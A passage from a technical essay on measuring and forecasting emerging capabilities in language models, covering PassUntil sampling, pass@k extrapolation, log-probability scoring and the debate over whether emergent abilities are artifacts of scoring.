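This could mislead a forecaster. Suppose the success probability on every task rises tenfold every 10,000 training steps, and someone measures it with r = 1 when it is 0.00001 and again when it is 0.0001. The average estimates are 0.000115 and 0.00092. A straight line through their logarithms reaches 0.1 after another 22,500 steps, but the model needs 30,000, so the forecast take-off comes a quarter too early.

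When r is at least 2, the corrected estimate is (r − 1)/(K − 1). *On a method of estimating frequencies* (Haldane, 1945) proved that it is unbiased, and *Estimation of a probability in inverse binomial sampling* (Mendo, 2010) notes that no other unbiased estimate based on this stopping rule has a smaller variance. When r = 1, the formula gives zero whenever K is above 1. The only unbiased estimate is then 1 if the first sample passes and 0 otherwise, which is the same as a single-attempt test.

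An unbiased estimate can still be very noisy. Mendo measures the error as the ratio of estimate to truth or truth to estimate, whichever is larger. With a slightly different estimate, √(r(r − 1))/K, 75 passes are enough to keep the average ratio below 1.1, however small p is. With r = 2, the average ratio is about 2.2, so a single PassUntil estimate from two passes is only good for judging the order of magnitude.

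### Estimating the logarithm instead

If the plan is to plot progress on a logarithmic scale, the tester can estimate the logarithm directly, and for this r = 1 works well. van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020), in *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling*, needed such an estimate for models of human behaviour. They sample until the first success and then compute

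estimate of ln p = −(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(K − 1))

or zero if K is 1. This is unbiased for every p above zero. Its standard deviation never exceeds about 1.28, which corresponds to a factor of 3.6 in p. Averaging over 20 tasks reduces that to a factor of about 1.3. Anyone who has kept the values of K from PassUntil runs with r = 1 could recalculate the scores this way without taking new samples, provided that every task ended in a success. *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (2024) uses the same kind of sampling to estimate log odds, which almost equal ln p when p is small, to an accuracy chosen in advance.

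Averaging logarithms also keeps progress on hard tasks visible. Hu and colleagues published their models' success rates on two HumanEval problems. From the 0.5-billion-parameter model to the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the rate on the hard problem rose 13-fold, from 0.000625 to 0.008125, while the rate on the easy one roughly doubled, from 0.36 to 0.80. The hard problem accounts for less than 2% of the improvement in the plain average of the two rates.

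### What a zero means

A task that reaches the cap without a single pass gets an estimate of zero, but the failures only set an upper limit on the success probability, as did the 128 failed attempts in the study by Wang and colleagues. After n failures, the limit is about 3/n. At that success probability, all n samples would fail about 5% of the time. The success probability could still be as high as 0.0003 after 10,000 failures, or 0.00003 after 100,000.

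The limit matters for the hard HumanEval problem, where Hu and colleagues report a success rate of zero for their three smallest models. Every rate they give for the two problems is a whole multiple of 1/1,600, which is what counting passes among 1,600 samples would produce. A single r/K with r of 1 or 2 cannot equal one of those rates, 0.797, because the nearest possible values are 2/3 and 1. If they did use 1,600 samples, the bias of r/K does not affect these figures, but the three zeros rule out only rates above about 0.002. The success rate on the hard problem could have risen across all three models while staying too low to detect.

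A success rate of zero also can't be shown on a logarithmic plot, because zero has no logarithm. Hu and colleagues tested their models on eight tasks that require odd patterns, such as rewriting a date with exclamation marks between its parts. On three of the tasks, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded within 100,000 samples per question, so the curves for those tasks start at a larger model. Leaving out failures like this biases the start of a curve upwards, because a model near the detection limit is plotted only if it happened to succeed at least once.

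The unbiased estimate works better with a cap. If a task reaches the cap C with m < r passes, scoring it as m/C keeps the average unbiased. A score of zero can then be validly included in the average, although its logarithm is still undefined.

Each of those eight tests had 20 questions. If a model fails all 20 with 100,000 samples each, or two million samples in total, its average success probability on those questions is very unlikely to exceed 1.5 in a million. But it could be far higher on other questions of the same kind. Suppose the model succeeds 10% of the time on one in every hundred such questions and never on the rest. Its average success probability is then 0.001, but a random set of 20 questions has an 82% chance of including none that it can solve, in which case more samples on those questions would not produce any successes.

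Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give a formula that separates the two sources of error. With M tasks and N attempts at each, the variance of the measured average is

(τ² + average of p(1 − p)/N) / M

where τ² is the variance of the true success probabilities between tasks. Extra attempts reduce only the second term in the bracket, while extra tasks reduce both. For a fixed total number of attempts, the formula gives the smallest error when each task gets one attempt. When suitable tasks are plentiful, it is therefore better to add tasks than to resample the same ones, if only the average matters. Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested enlarging the test set in 2023. PassUntil is more useful when good tasks are scarce, or when someone wants to follow progress on each task separately.

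### The cost, and shortcuts with pass@k

Without a cap, PassUntil needs r/p samples per task on average. At p = 0.00001, two passes take an average of 200,000 samples, twice the usual cap of 100,000. A run on such a task reaches the cap before its second pass about 74% of the time. Tasks the model cannot do at all use the most samples, since each one runs to the cap and returns a zero.

In fixed-budget sampling, a tester takes a number of samples b, set in advance, for each task, counts the s that pass, and estimates the success probability p as s/b. This estimate is unbiased, but with 1,000 samples, a success probability of 0.0001 gives an estimate of zero 90% of the time, while one of 0.1 gives about 100 passes, far more than a rough estimate needs. Van Opheusden and colleagues compare the rare case to losing 100 bets in a row on a slot machine. The win rate is probably low, but a gambler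 can't tell from those losses whether it is 0.1% or 0.01%, which is a large difference on a logarithmic scale.

Researchers usually use fixed budgets to estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a task where each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a p of 0.0001 gives a pass@10,000 of 63%. A large k makes very small rates visible but hides differences between higher ones. At k = 10,000, rates of 0.001 and 0.01 both give a pass@k above 99.9%. Averaged over a whole test, pass@k is roughly the share of tasks with a success probability above 1/k.

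The standard estimator goes back to the paper that introduced HumanEval in 2021. It calculates the share of all possible groups of k samples that would contain at least one pass:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(b − s, k) / C(b, k)

Here C(b, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of b. If two of 10,000 samples pass, the estimate of pass@1,000 is 0.19. The formula works only if b is at least k, so by itself it cannot estimate pass@k for more attempts than the tester has made.

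Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, tried to predict pass@k at large k from small sampling budgets. The common method fits a straight line to the logarithm of pass@k against the logarithm of k, then extends it to larger k. They object that the estimates for different k come from the same samples, so they are not independent, and that some estimates are noisier than others. They add that the straight line may hold only at values of k beyond the data. In their experiments, the extended lines often predicted pass rates above 100%.

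They instead model how difficulty varies between tasks. They assume that the success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape is set by two parameters. They choose the parameters that make the observed numbers of passes most likely, and then calculate pass@k from the fitted curve. To save samples, they always make the next attempt on the task with the fewest passes so far, breaking ties in favor of the task with the fewest attempts. This amounts to running PassUntil on all tasks in parallel with a shared budget, because a task that has passed once is not attempted again until every other task has passed once.

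Kazdan and colleagues tested the method on competition programming, mathematics and harmful requests, where earlier researchers had recorded 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 tasks. Its predictions for up to 1,000 attempts were closer to the recorded results than those of earlier methods. The method therefore reduces the number of attempts needed to estimate pass@k, but the test is weaker evidence about capabilities near zero, because Kazdan and colleagues could not check success rates below 0.0001 with 10,000 attempts per task. They also say that large developers need predictions for values of k several orders of magnitude higher.

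An example shows why extrapolation could fail there. Suppose half the tasks in a test have a success probability of 0.1. In one version, the other half are impossible, and in a second version, they have a success probability of 0.00001. With 100 attempts per task, the results of the two versions would almost certainly look the same. Yet pass@100,000 is 50% in the first version and about 82% in the second. A fitted beta distribution gives every task some chance of success, so it predicts that pass@k will eventually approach 100% even if half the tasks are impossible.

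*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a weighted mixture of several beta distributions, which can describe a separate group of very hard tasks. But no curve can recover a difference that doesn't appear in the samples. Milletarì and Kundu also mention work by Dewasurendra on how much a given number of samples can establish about pass@k at larger k.

Kazdan and colleagues also derive how best to distribute samples if the success probabilities were known. Each task should get a number of samples proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)), which is largest at p = 1/(2k). To predict pass@1,000, the tester should therefore concentrate on tasks with success probabilities near 1 in 2,000. Impossible tasks should get no samples, but a tester who always chose the task with the fewest passes would spend most of a large budget on them.

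### Passes that do not reflect the skill

At very low success rates, accidental passes can easily outnumber genuine ones. In the film test, Hu and colleagues accepted any output that contained the film's title. Some titles are common words such as "it", which even a very weak model will write sooner or later. Small and large models passed these questions at similar rates, so Hu and colleagues removed nine of the 50 film questions. They also removed three of the 50 date questions because they could be solved by copying a date from the text.

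This removes the obvious cases, but other guesses are harder to spot. Suppose a small model ignores the emojis and names one of 1,000 famous films at random. If all the correct films are among them, its success rate is 0.001. An even smaller model that cannot yet produce the titles would score close to zero. The difference would look like early progress in reading emojis, although the larger model has only learned film titles. A tester could check for this by counting how often the answers to one question contain the correct film for another. If this rate is similar to the success rate, the model is guessing.

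Multiple-choice tests are unsuitable for the same reason, and Hu and colleagues exclude them. With four options, guessing gives a score of 25%. Distinguishing 25.1% from 25% at two standard errors takes about 750,000 samples, whereas 3,000 are usually enough to detect a rate of 0.1% on a test where guessing never works. A model's bias towards option A can also shift the score by more than the early progress does. Early progress is even harder to detect on sparse parity, which has only two possible answers. In the worked example with blocks of 1,000 bits, the error is still 49.95% three quarters of the way to take-off, and detecting the difference from 50% would take about four million inputs.

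Errors in checking have a similar effect. If the checker accepts one wrong answer in 1,000, a model with a true success probability of 0.0001 passes at a rate of about 0.0011, and ten of every eleven passes are false. If the true probability rises tenfold, the measured rate rises only 1.8-fold. Hu and colleagues suggest that a pass could also be defined as GPT-4 preferring the model's answer to its own, but an AI judge would have to be wrong extremely rarely to be useful at these rates. Rejecting correct answers does less damage. A checker that rejects half of them halves every estimate but doesn't change the trend, unless the share it rejects changes as the model improves.

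A correct answer can also follow from wrong reasoning. In the film test, the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, but only the title counted. PassUntil makes the reasoning fairly easy to inspect because it stops after a few passes. With 41 film questions and r = 2, each model has at most 82 accepted answers, and a person could read them all. If the reader rejects an answer, sampling should continue until another one passes. Reading the answers would also catch faulty checks.

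### Temperature and long tasks

The success probability also depends on how the tester samples. Language models have a temperature setting, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities from which the model picks each token. At a temperature of 1, the model uses its probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, it squares them and rescales them to add up to one.

Suppose the correct answer is a single token to which the model gives a probability of 0.001, while one wrong token has 0.9 and 99 others share the rest equally. At a temperature of 1, the correct answer turns up once in 1,000 samples. At 0.5, it turns up about once in 800,000. Temperature also changes how fast the success rate grows, because doubling the correct token's probability doubles the rate at a temperature of 1 but quadruples it at 0.5. Two measurements of a model's progress are comparable only if the tester used the same temperature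 for both. A tester who finds a near-zero rate at one temperature also learns little about how often users will see the behaviour at another.

Long agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, are the hardest to test this way. If one attempt takes an hour, 100,000 attempts take more than 11 years of running time for a single task and a single checkpoint. A tester who runs only 100 attempts and sees them all fail can rule out only success probabilities above about 3%. The calculations also assume that each attempt starts from scratch with the same chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods in which the model reflects on its failures or uses error messages to repair its code, although many agents work this way.

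A tester can reduce the number of attempts needed by dividing the task into stages and starting the model at the beginning of each. If a task has three stages and the model passes each with probability 0.05, it completes the whole task once in 8,000 attempts on average, but passes each stage about once in 20. Multiplying the three rates gives the overall success rate only if the chance of passing a stage does not depend on how the model reached it. If the tester prepares a tidy starting point for the third stage, the model may pass that stage more often than it would after completing the first two itself.

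## Can the probability of the correct answer replace sampling?

Sampling is a slow way to estimate how likely a language model is to write the correct answer. Before the model picks a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A tester who has the correct answer written out can use these probabilities to calculate that likelihood directly.

The tester gives the model the question followed by the correct answer and records the probability the model assigns to each token of the answer. Suppose the answer has three tokens. The model gives the first a probability of 0.2, the second 0.5 after seeing the first, and the third 0.9 after seeing both. The whole answer has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09. A transformer processes all positions at the same time, so this takes one pass through the network. PassUntil would need about 11 samples on average to produce the answer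 once.

Calculating the probability directly saves much more computation when the correct answer is unlikely. If an answer has twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.25, the whole answer has about one chance in a trillion. Finding it by sampling would be impractical, but calculating its probability still takes a single pass and has no sampling error.

Testers usually work with the logarithm of this probability, the log-probability, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The three tokens contribute −1.6, −0.7 and −0.1, which add up to −2.4. An improvement on one token therefore raises the sum by the same amount, however unlikely the other tokens are. In the earlier ten-step task, as success per step rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in increments of 0.1, the log-probability rises fairly evenly, from −6.9 to −5.1, −3.6, −2.2 and −1.1.

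### How much of a jump comes from the score

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the scoring creates many of the jumps described in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). An exact-match score requires every token to be right, so it behaves like the ten-step task.

They tested this on GPT-3 models of four sizes, which had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Under exact match, the ability to produce answers of four or five digits seemed to appear suddenly. They then counted how many tokens they would have to add, delete or replace to correct the same outputs. By this measure, the models improved smoothly with size. With a larger test set, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

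Schaeffer and colleagues also went through a published list of emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. Over 92% of them appeared under either exact match or a grade that gives a point only if the correct option has the highest probability. This share is less informative if most of the tasks use those two scores anyway.

The small models' outputs contained information that the score left out, and this finding is useful for early detection. Four model sizes are too few to show that growth between them is smooth, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that some abilities may really appear abruptly.

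### The trouble with wrong answers

A year later, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the point at which multiple-choice tests lose this information. They used five families of open models (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) and twelve widely used benchmarks. Such tests often involve no sampling at all. The test software works out a mark in four stages:

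1. It computes the log-probability of the correct answer among everything the model could write.
2. It converts this into an ordinary probability.
3. It computes the probabilities of the wrong options too, and divides the correct answer's probability by the total.
4. It gives a point if the correct answer has the largest share, and nothing otherwise.

For each question, the researchers measured how strongly the result of each stage correlates with training compute across the models of a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first stage. The second stage keeps the models in the same order, so rank correlations do not change. At the third stage, which takes the wrong options into account, only about 40% of the questions still had a correlation above 0.75, and the fourth stage lowered the figure further.

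They also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the shares instead of awarding a point. It is continuous, but it did about as badly as the shares. So a continuous score does not help if the wrong options have already affected it. The other benchmarks showed much the same pattern.

An example with one wrong option shows how this can happen:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
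| Probability of the correct answer | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Probability of the wrong answer | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Log-probability of the correct answer | −3.9 | −3.2 |
| Correct answer's share | 40% | 33% |
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 |

The larger model's accuracy is still zero, but when it writes freely, it is twice as likely to produce the correct answer. That is an improvement unless the skill consists in telling the correct answer from the tempting one. In that case the model has got worse, because the correct answer's share has fallen.

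Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options typically rise together as compute grows, but for a given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong options can vary by many orders of magnitude. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because a shift between two wrong options affects accuracy only if one of them has enough probability to beat the correct answer. Forecasting accuracy would therefore require a separate curve for every option of every question.

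Those curves would have to be very accurate. Suppose the correct answer starts with a probability of 0.02 and the wrong answer with 0.03, and every tenfold increase in compute doubles the first and multiplies the second by 1.5. The two probabilities become equal after 1.4 such increases. If the wrong answer's factor is 1.8 instead of 1.5, they become equal after almost four, which requires nearly 300 times as much compute. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether anyone can fit and extrapolate such curves, and they did not test forecasts on held-out models.

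### Language or skill?

The strong correlation at the first stage may partly reflect the model learning which words are common, rather than the skill itself. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives any five-token answer a log-probability of about −54. Once it has learned which words are common, it might give each of the five tokens one chance in 1,000, which raises the log-probability to −35. The answer is then about 300 million times more likely, even though the model is not yet using the question. Some of the series in the 2024 study include checkpoints this early. The one for Pythia-12B begins after two million tokens of training text, and one from LLM360 begins at zero.

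One remedy is to subtract the answer's log-probability without the question from its log-probability with the question. The difference, called pointwise mutual information (PMI), measures how much the question raises the answer's probability. In the example above, the correct answer's probability rose from 0.02 to 0.04. If its probability without the question rose from 0.01 to 0.02, the PMI is unchanged, and the whole gain comes from the model using the answer's wording more often.

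*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) describes running this comparison on intermediate checkpoints of several language models, scoring each answer option once after the question and once after an empty context. The whole project, which also included generated answers, took roughly 18,000 GPU-hours. A single pass takes little compute, but the number of passes grows with each additional checkpoint, prompt format and answer option.

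Another remedy is to take the correct answers to other questions of the same kind and score them as answers to this one. If their log-probabilities rise as fast as the correct answer's, the model is learning what answers look like rather than which one is correct.

### One reference answer among many

A question often has several acceptable answers, such as "12", "twelve" and "The answer is 12", but the calculation covers only the one that the tester wrote down. The result is therefore a lower limit on the success probability at a temperature of 1, and for long answers it is too low to be useful. If a worked solution has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.7, the whole text has a probability of about 3 in 10 quadrillion. The same model might solve the problem in one attempt out of 20 by writing a different solution.

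The trend may still be informative. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested this on written solutions to mathematics problems. They took checkpoints of eight Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and used 128 problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and 128 from MATH (competition problems). They computed the probability of the reference solution that comes with each problem, and sampled the models' own solutions to estimate pass@k. Then they fitted

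−log(pass@k) = ξ + K · (−log G)^κ

where G is the average probability of the reference solutions, and ξ, K and κ are fitted numbers that depend on k.

Raising the probability per token from 0.7 to 0.75 makes the 100-token solution about a thousand times more likely. With ξ = 0, κ = 1 and K = 0.1, the pass rate given by the formula doubles, from 2.8% to 5.6%.

The formula fitted GSM8K well. Its fitted parameters hardly changed when Schaeffer and colleagues left out the models trained with the most compute, even when the remaining models had used up to 100,000 times less compute than the largest. But its predictions for the largest model were no better overall than those of formulas based on compute or on model size and data. They were slightly better for small k and slightly worse for large k. On MATH, the exponent κ was stable over only about a 100-fold range of compute.

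G also calls for caution because it averages probabilities rather than their logarithms, so a few short or easy solutions can determine almost all of it. If one solution has a probability of one in a million and the other 127 have practically none, the average reflects only that one. Another limitation is that the formula converts a model's own G into a pass rate, so forecasting the pass rate of a model that does not exist yet requires forecasting its G first.

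Schaeffer and colleagues do not know why the probability of one reference solution predicts success so well when a problem probably has an enormous number of valid solutions. They also ask whether it would still predict success if developers optimised heavily for it.

The way a model splits text into tokens causes a smaller error of the same kind. A model may be able to write "42" as one token or as "4" followed by "2", and a single pass gives the probability of only one of these. To get the exact probability of the text, the tester would have to add up the probabilities of all possible splits.

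Per-token averages also make models hard to compare, because models split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a 12-letter answer into three tokens with a probability of 1/8 each, and another splits it into six with a probability of about 0.35 each. Both give the whole answer a probability of about 1 in 512, but the second model's average per token looks much better. Dividing the answer's total negative log probability, about 9 bits, by its length in bytes removes the difference. Both models then score about 0.75 bits per byte, where a lower number means a more likely answer. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) uses bits per byte to follow reference answers across training checkpoints and lists the results separately from the scores for generated answers.

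### Reasoning before the answer

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model's chance of being correct is the probability of each piece of reasoning it might write times the probability of the correct answer after it, summed over all possible reasoning. Suppose a model reasons well 5% of the time, and its chance of then giving the correct answer is 90% after good reasoning and 1% after poor reasoning. Its overall chance is about 5.5%. A tester who scores the answer without any reasoning might get 1%. A tester who supplies good reasoning gets 90%, which mostly shows that the model can finish what someone else has worked out.

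The tester can also let the model write its own reasoning many times and record the probability of the correct answer after each attempt. This removes chance from the final answer but not from the reasoning. If good reasoning turns up once in 10,000 attempts, 100 attempts will miss it 99% of the time, so this method can miss rare successes just as ordinary sampling does.

In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) instead score reasoning written by leading models. Their method, rBridge, measures the probability a small model assigns to this reasoning and weights the result by its relevance to the task. The small models have at most a billion parameters, whereas reliable reasoning often appears only above seven billion. Koh and colleagues report that rBridge correlated better with reasoning performance than other methods on six benchmarks,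 at sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters. They also report that it ranked training datasets with less than a hundredth of the compute the best alternative needed.

This is the most encouraging result for early detection, because small models carried usable information about a skill that they could not yet show reliably. But ranking datasets is easier than predicting a take-off, because an error that affects all datasets equally doesn't change the ranking but can still put the predicted take-off at the wrong model size. The method also needs written examples of good reasoning to score. For a skill that no model has, people would have to write them, and a model trained to reason at length may give a low probability to a short human solution even if it could solve the problem its own way.

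*Speculative Refinement* (2026) gives another example of the gap between scoring an answer and writing it. One model in the paper generates text by filling in masked words over several rounds. The number of rounds affects what the model writes but not its likelihood score. A more conventional model beat it 55% to 46% when both scored given endings to HellaSwag passages, but on tasks with written answers, the comparison depended on the number of rounds. The contrast is only suggestive because the tasks were different.

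Developers can also use answer likelihoods more modestly, to reduce noise when they compare training recipes. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) notes that accuracy on single tasks varies a lot between checkpoints, especially in small models, so it also reports bits per byte for HellaSwag and for an average of eight tasks. Where the task results formed a clear curve, the best batch size was about the same as the one found using pretraining loss, in models of 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) instead reduces the compute needed for monitoring by replacing tasks that require written answers with multiple-choice versions, but the scores then depend on the wrong options again.

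### Jumps that survive a continuous score

Some jumps remain even with a probability score, which suggests that thresholds in the scoring do not cause them all. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) plotted a log-probability score for MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), and both still showed a flat stretch followed by a rise. Berti and colleagues make a similar objection to the 2023 paper. They read its data as showing that modular arithmetic and some translation tasks, among others, remain discontinuous after the change of score.

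Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide the most detailed evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. On eight of their twelve benchmarks, performance improved from the start. On MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, accuracy stayed at chance until the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2. The probability of the correct option also rose sharply only after the loss fell below such a threshold.

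The Brier score did improve earlier, but Du and colleagues warn that this need not mean progress on the task. A model that always assigns 100% probability to a random option out of four has an average Brier score of 1.5. One that assigns 25% to each option scores 0.75, which is better, even though it is no more able to identify the correct answer.

The format of MMLU may explain part of the flat stretch. In the usual version, the model answers with a letter from A to D. Once it has learned to do that, it gives each letter a probability of about 0.25, and the log-probability of the correct letter stays near −1.4 until the model can tell which one is right. The same thing happens to a network learning parity, because it chooses between two labels. Scoring the text of the option instead of its letter would let the log-probability change more early in training, but some of that change would only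 reflect the model getting better at language in general.

A probability score still helps on such a test because it is more precise than accuracy. Suppose the probability of the correct letter varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 14,000 questions, roughly the size of MMLU, the average probability has a standard error of 0.08 percentage points, while accuracy at the level of guessing has a standard error of 0.37 points. Accuracy would need about 19 times as many questions to be as precise. A rise from 25.0% to 25.3% looks flat under either score on a plot that runs from 0 to 100%, but only the probability score is precise enough to distinguish it from noise.

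GSM8K is a more hopeful case. Du and colleagues found that performance stayed flat there too until the loss fell to about the same level, 2.2, but they scored answers by exact match. In the Pythia models, the likelihood of GSM8K reference solutions tracked the pass rate over a 100,000-fold range of compute. The models differ, so this does not prove that the plateau would disappear if Du and colleagues' models were scored by likelihood.

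The product of weights gives a reason to expect some jumps to survive. In that model, skill strength grows by a constant percentage per step from a tiny start. Suppose the model computes a raw score for the correct answer before converting it to a probability, and the skill adds up to 8 to that score in proportion to its strength. Without the skill, the answer has a probability of 0.001. With the growth curve from the two-factor example, the numbers are:

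| Training steps | Share of full skill strength | Probability of the answer | Log-probability | Gain due to the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | −6.91 | 0.0008 |
| 1,000 | 0.0007 | 0.0010 | −6.90 | 0.006 |
| 2,000 | 0.005 | 0.0010 | −6.86 | 0.04 |
| 3,000 | 0.04 | 0.0014 | −6.60 | 0.31 |
| 4,000 | 0.23 | 0.006 | −5.08 | 1.8 |
| 5,000 | 0.69 | 0.20 | −1.62 | 5.3 |
| 6,000 | 0.94 | 0.65 | −0.43 | 6.5 |

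The log-probability turns upwards about 1,000 training steps before an ordinary test would show much improvement, but it also has a plateau. Taking the logarithm straightens the curve when the plateau comes from multiplying the probabilities of several steps, but not when it comes from multiplying weights, as it does here, because the log-probability grows in proportion to skill strength, which is still tiny during the plateau.

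This also limits what the correlations in the 2024 study can show, because a log-probability can jump and still have a high correlation. The log-probabilities in the table rise at every step, so their rank correlation with training time is a perfect 1. Their Pearson correlation, which measures how closely points follow a straight line, is 0.89, well above the 0.75 cut-off that Schaeffer and colleagues used.

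The last column contains an early signal, since the gain multiplies by about seven every thousand steps from the beginning. But to detect it, a tester would have to know to within a few thousandths what the log-probability would have been without the skill, and general improvement in language can change the log-probability by whole units over the same period.

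## How far ahead does an early trend reach?

To forecast from an early signal, you have to assume how it will continue. The easiest case is a success probability p that follows the logistic curve of the two-factor model. Then ln(p/(1 − p)) rises in a straight line over training time, so two readings determine the line.

Suppose a tester measures a success probability of 0.001 and, 100 training steps later, one of 0.002. On the transformed scale these readings are −6.907 and −6.213, a rise of 0.694 in 100 steps. If the line continues at that rate, it reaches zero, where the success probability is one half, about 995 steps after the first reading. The second reading therefore gives nearly 900 steps of warning before the halfway point, while a test with 100 single attempts would probably show no success at either reading.

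The forecast date is sensitive to small errors in the readings, though. If the second reading is 10% too high, the forecast drops to about 875 steps, and if it is 10% too low, the forecast rises to about 1,170. Measuring a success probability of 0.002 with a standard error of 10% takes about 50,000 samples. The first reading needs twice as many samples for the same precision, because successes are half as common.

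A later second reading makes the forecast more accurate but leaves less time to use it. If the tester waits until the success probability reaches 0.01, 333 steps after the first reading, the same 10% error moves the forecast only to about 955 or 1,043 steps, and 10,000 samples are enough. But by then the lead time has shrunk from 895 steps to 662.

### The same readings under other growth laws

More samples don't help if the assumed curve is wrong. In the parity network that multiplies several weighted sums, suppose three equal factors w each start at 0.1 and grow as dw/dt = w², so that w = 1/(10 − t). Their product is 0.001 at time 0 and 0.008 at time 5, and it reaches 0.5 at time 8.7. A tester who fits a logistic curve to the readings at times 0 and 5 would predict time 16.6, and so would expect to wait another 11.6 units after time 5 when only 3.7 remain.

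A sufficiently precise third reading would reveal the mistake. At time 2.5 the product is 0.00237, while the logistic curve through the other two readings gives 0.00283. If these were success probabilities, telling them apart at two standard errors would take about 44,000 samples, even if the other two readings were exact.

The next table uses the same two exact readings throughout, 0.001 at step 0 and 0.002 at step 100, and varies only k, the number of equal factors. Each factor w grows at a rate proportional to w^(k−1) · (1 − w^k), so the product w^k levels off at 1. With k = 2, the product follows a logistic curve.

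| Number of factors (k) | Step at which the product reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69,000 |
| 2 | 995 |
| 3 | 443 |
| 4 | 335 |

The two readings alone can't show which row is correct. A forecaster who assumes two factors when there are three expects to wait more than twice as long as the skill actually takes. Knowing the number of layers in a network isn't enough to identify the row either, because in Rawal and DeWeese's theory only the layers whose weights start small count towards k.

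### Forecasting from how often a skill occurs

Nam and colleagues calculated a skill's whole growth curve in advance from its frequency in the training data, instead of extending its early growth. They used the logistic formula with the correction they had fitted to a single-skill network.

Across at least ten runs, the skills for the five parity tasks took off at about the times the curves predicted. If the most frequent skill takes off after 1,000 steps and all skills start equally weak, the formula predicts that the four rarer ones will take off after about 3,000, 5,800, 9,200 and 13,100 steps.

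The experimenters could forecast the fifth skill well in advance, some 12,000 steps ahead, without having to measure a tiny quantity precisely. This was possible because they knew the frequencies exactly.

Nam and colleagues also trained a transformer on five tasks whose frequencies fell somewhat faster with rank, and recorded when each skill reached 5% of its full strength. Over five runs, the times grew with rank as the formula predicts, which makes the fifth skill take about 21 times as long as the first. This checks the ratios between the times, but not the times themselves.

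The five skills were unusually alike. Each depended on three of 32 bits and had the same full strength, and every training example belonged to exactly one skill. A task with four relevant bits would take off much later than its frequency suggests. Language skills differ in difficulty and share parts with one another, and nobody has a count of how often training texts involve long division, for example. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out complex interactions between skills.

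### A curve for model size

Developers often want to predict what a larger model will do before they train it. Hu and colleagues derived a prediction curve from the scaling law of pretraining loss, an empirical rule that loss falls as a power of model size.

They start with one token of the correct answer. For a model with N parameters, the loss on that token is cN^−α + L₀, where c and α are positive constants and L₀ is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The token's probability is exp(−loss), and the probability of the whole answer is the product over its tokens. Hu and colleagues then assume that L₀ is zero, since a good enough model would answer correctly, that all tokens improve with the same exponent, and that one wording of the answer accounts for nearly all successes. The product simplifies to

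success probability = exp(−cN^−α)

Taking logarithms twice gives a straight line in ln N:

ln(−ln p) = ln c − α · ln N

Suppose a model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and α is 0.3, so that −ln p halves with every tenfold increase in size. Models 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 times larger would then succeed about 0.3%, 5.6%, 24% and 49% of the time. On an ordinary plot the early points would look flat, but on the double-logarithmic scale they would lie on the same line as the later ones.

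Hu and colleagues fitted this curve to six models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the performance of a model with 2.4 billion. They did this for two series of models, one trained on code and the other on a mixture of code and text. The simpler method fits one curve to the average score on a test. The other fits a curve to each question and averages the predictions, because models can be close to solving an easy question when they have barely begun to improve on a hard one.

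Some questions were so hard that they produced too few successes to fit individual curves. For these, the researchers predicted the larger model's loss on the reference answer and converted it into a success rate, using a relation fitted on easier questions. The most accurate forecasts therefore combine PassUntil with answer likelihoods.

| Test and training data | Measured score at 2.4 billion | One curve per test (error) | One curve per question (error) |
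|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.990% | 6.550% (+9.3%) | 5.987% (−0.05%) |
| HumanEval, mixture | 4.279% | 5.191% (+21.3%) | 4.402% (+2.9%) |
| Date Understanding, mixture | 0.346% | 0.377% (+9.0%) | 0.352% (+1.7%) |
| Emoji Movie, mixture | 0.2608% | 0.2381% (−8.7%) | 0.3112% (+19.3%) |

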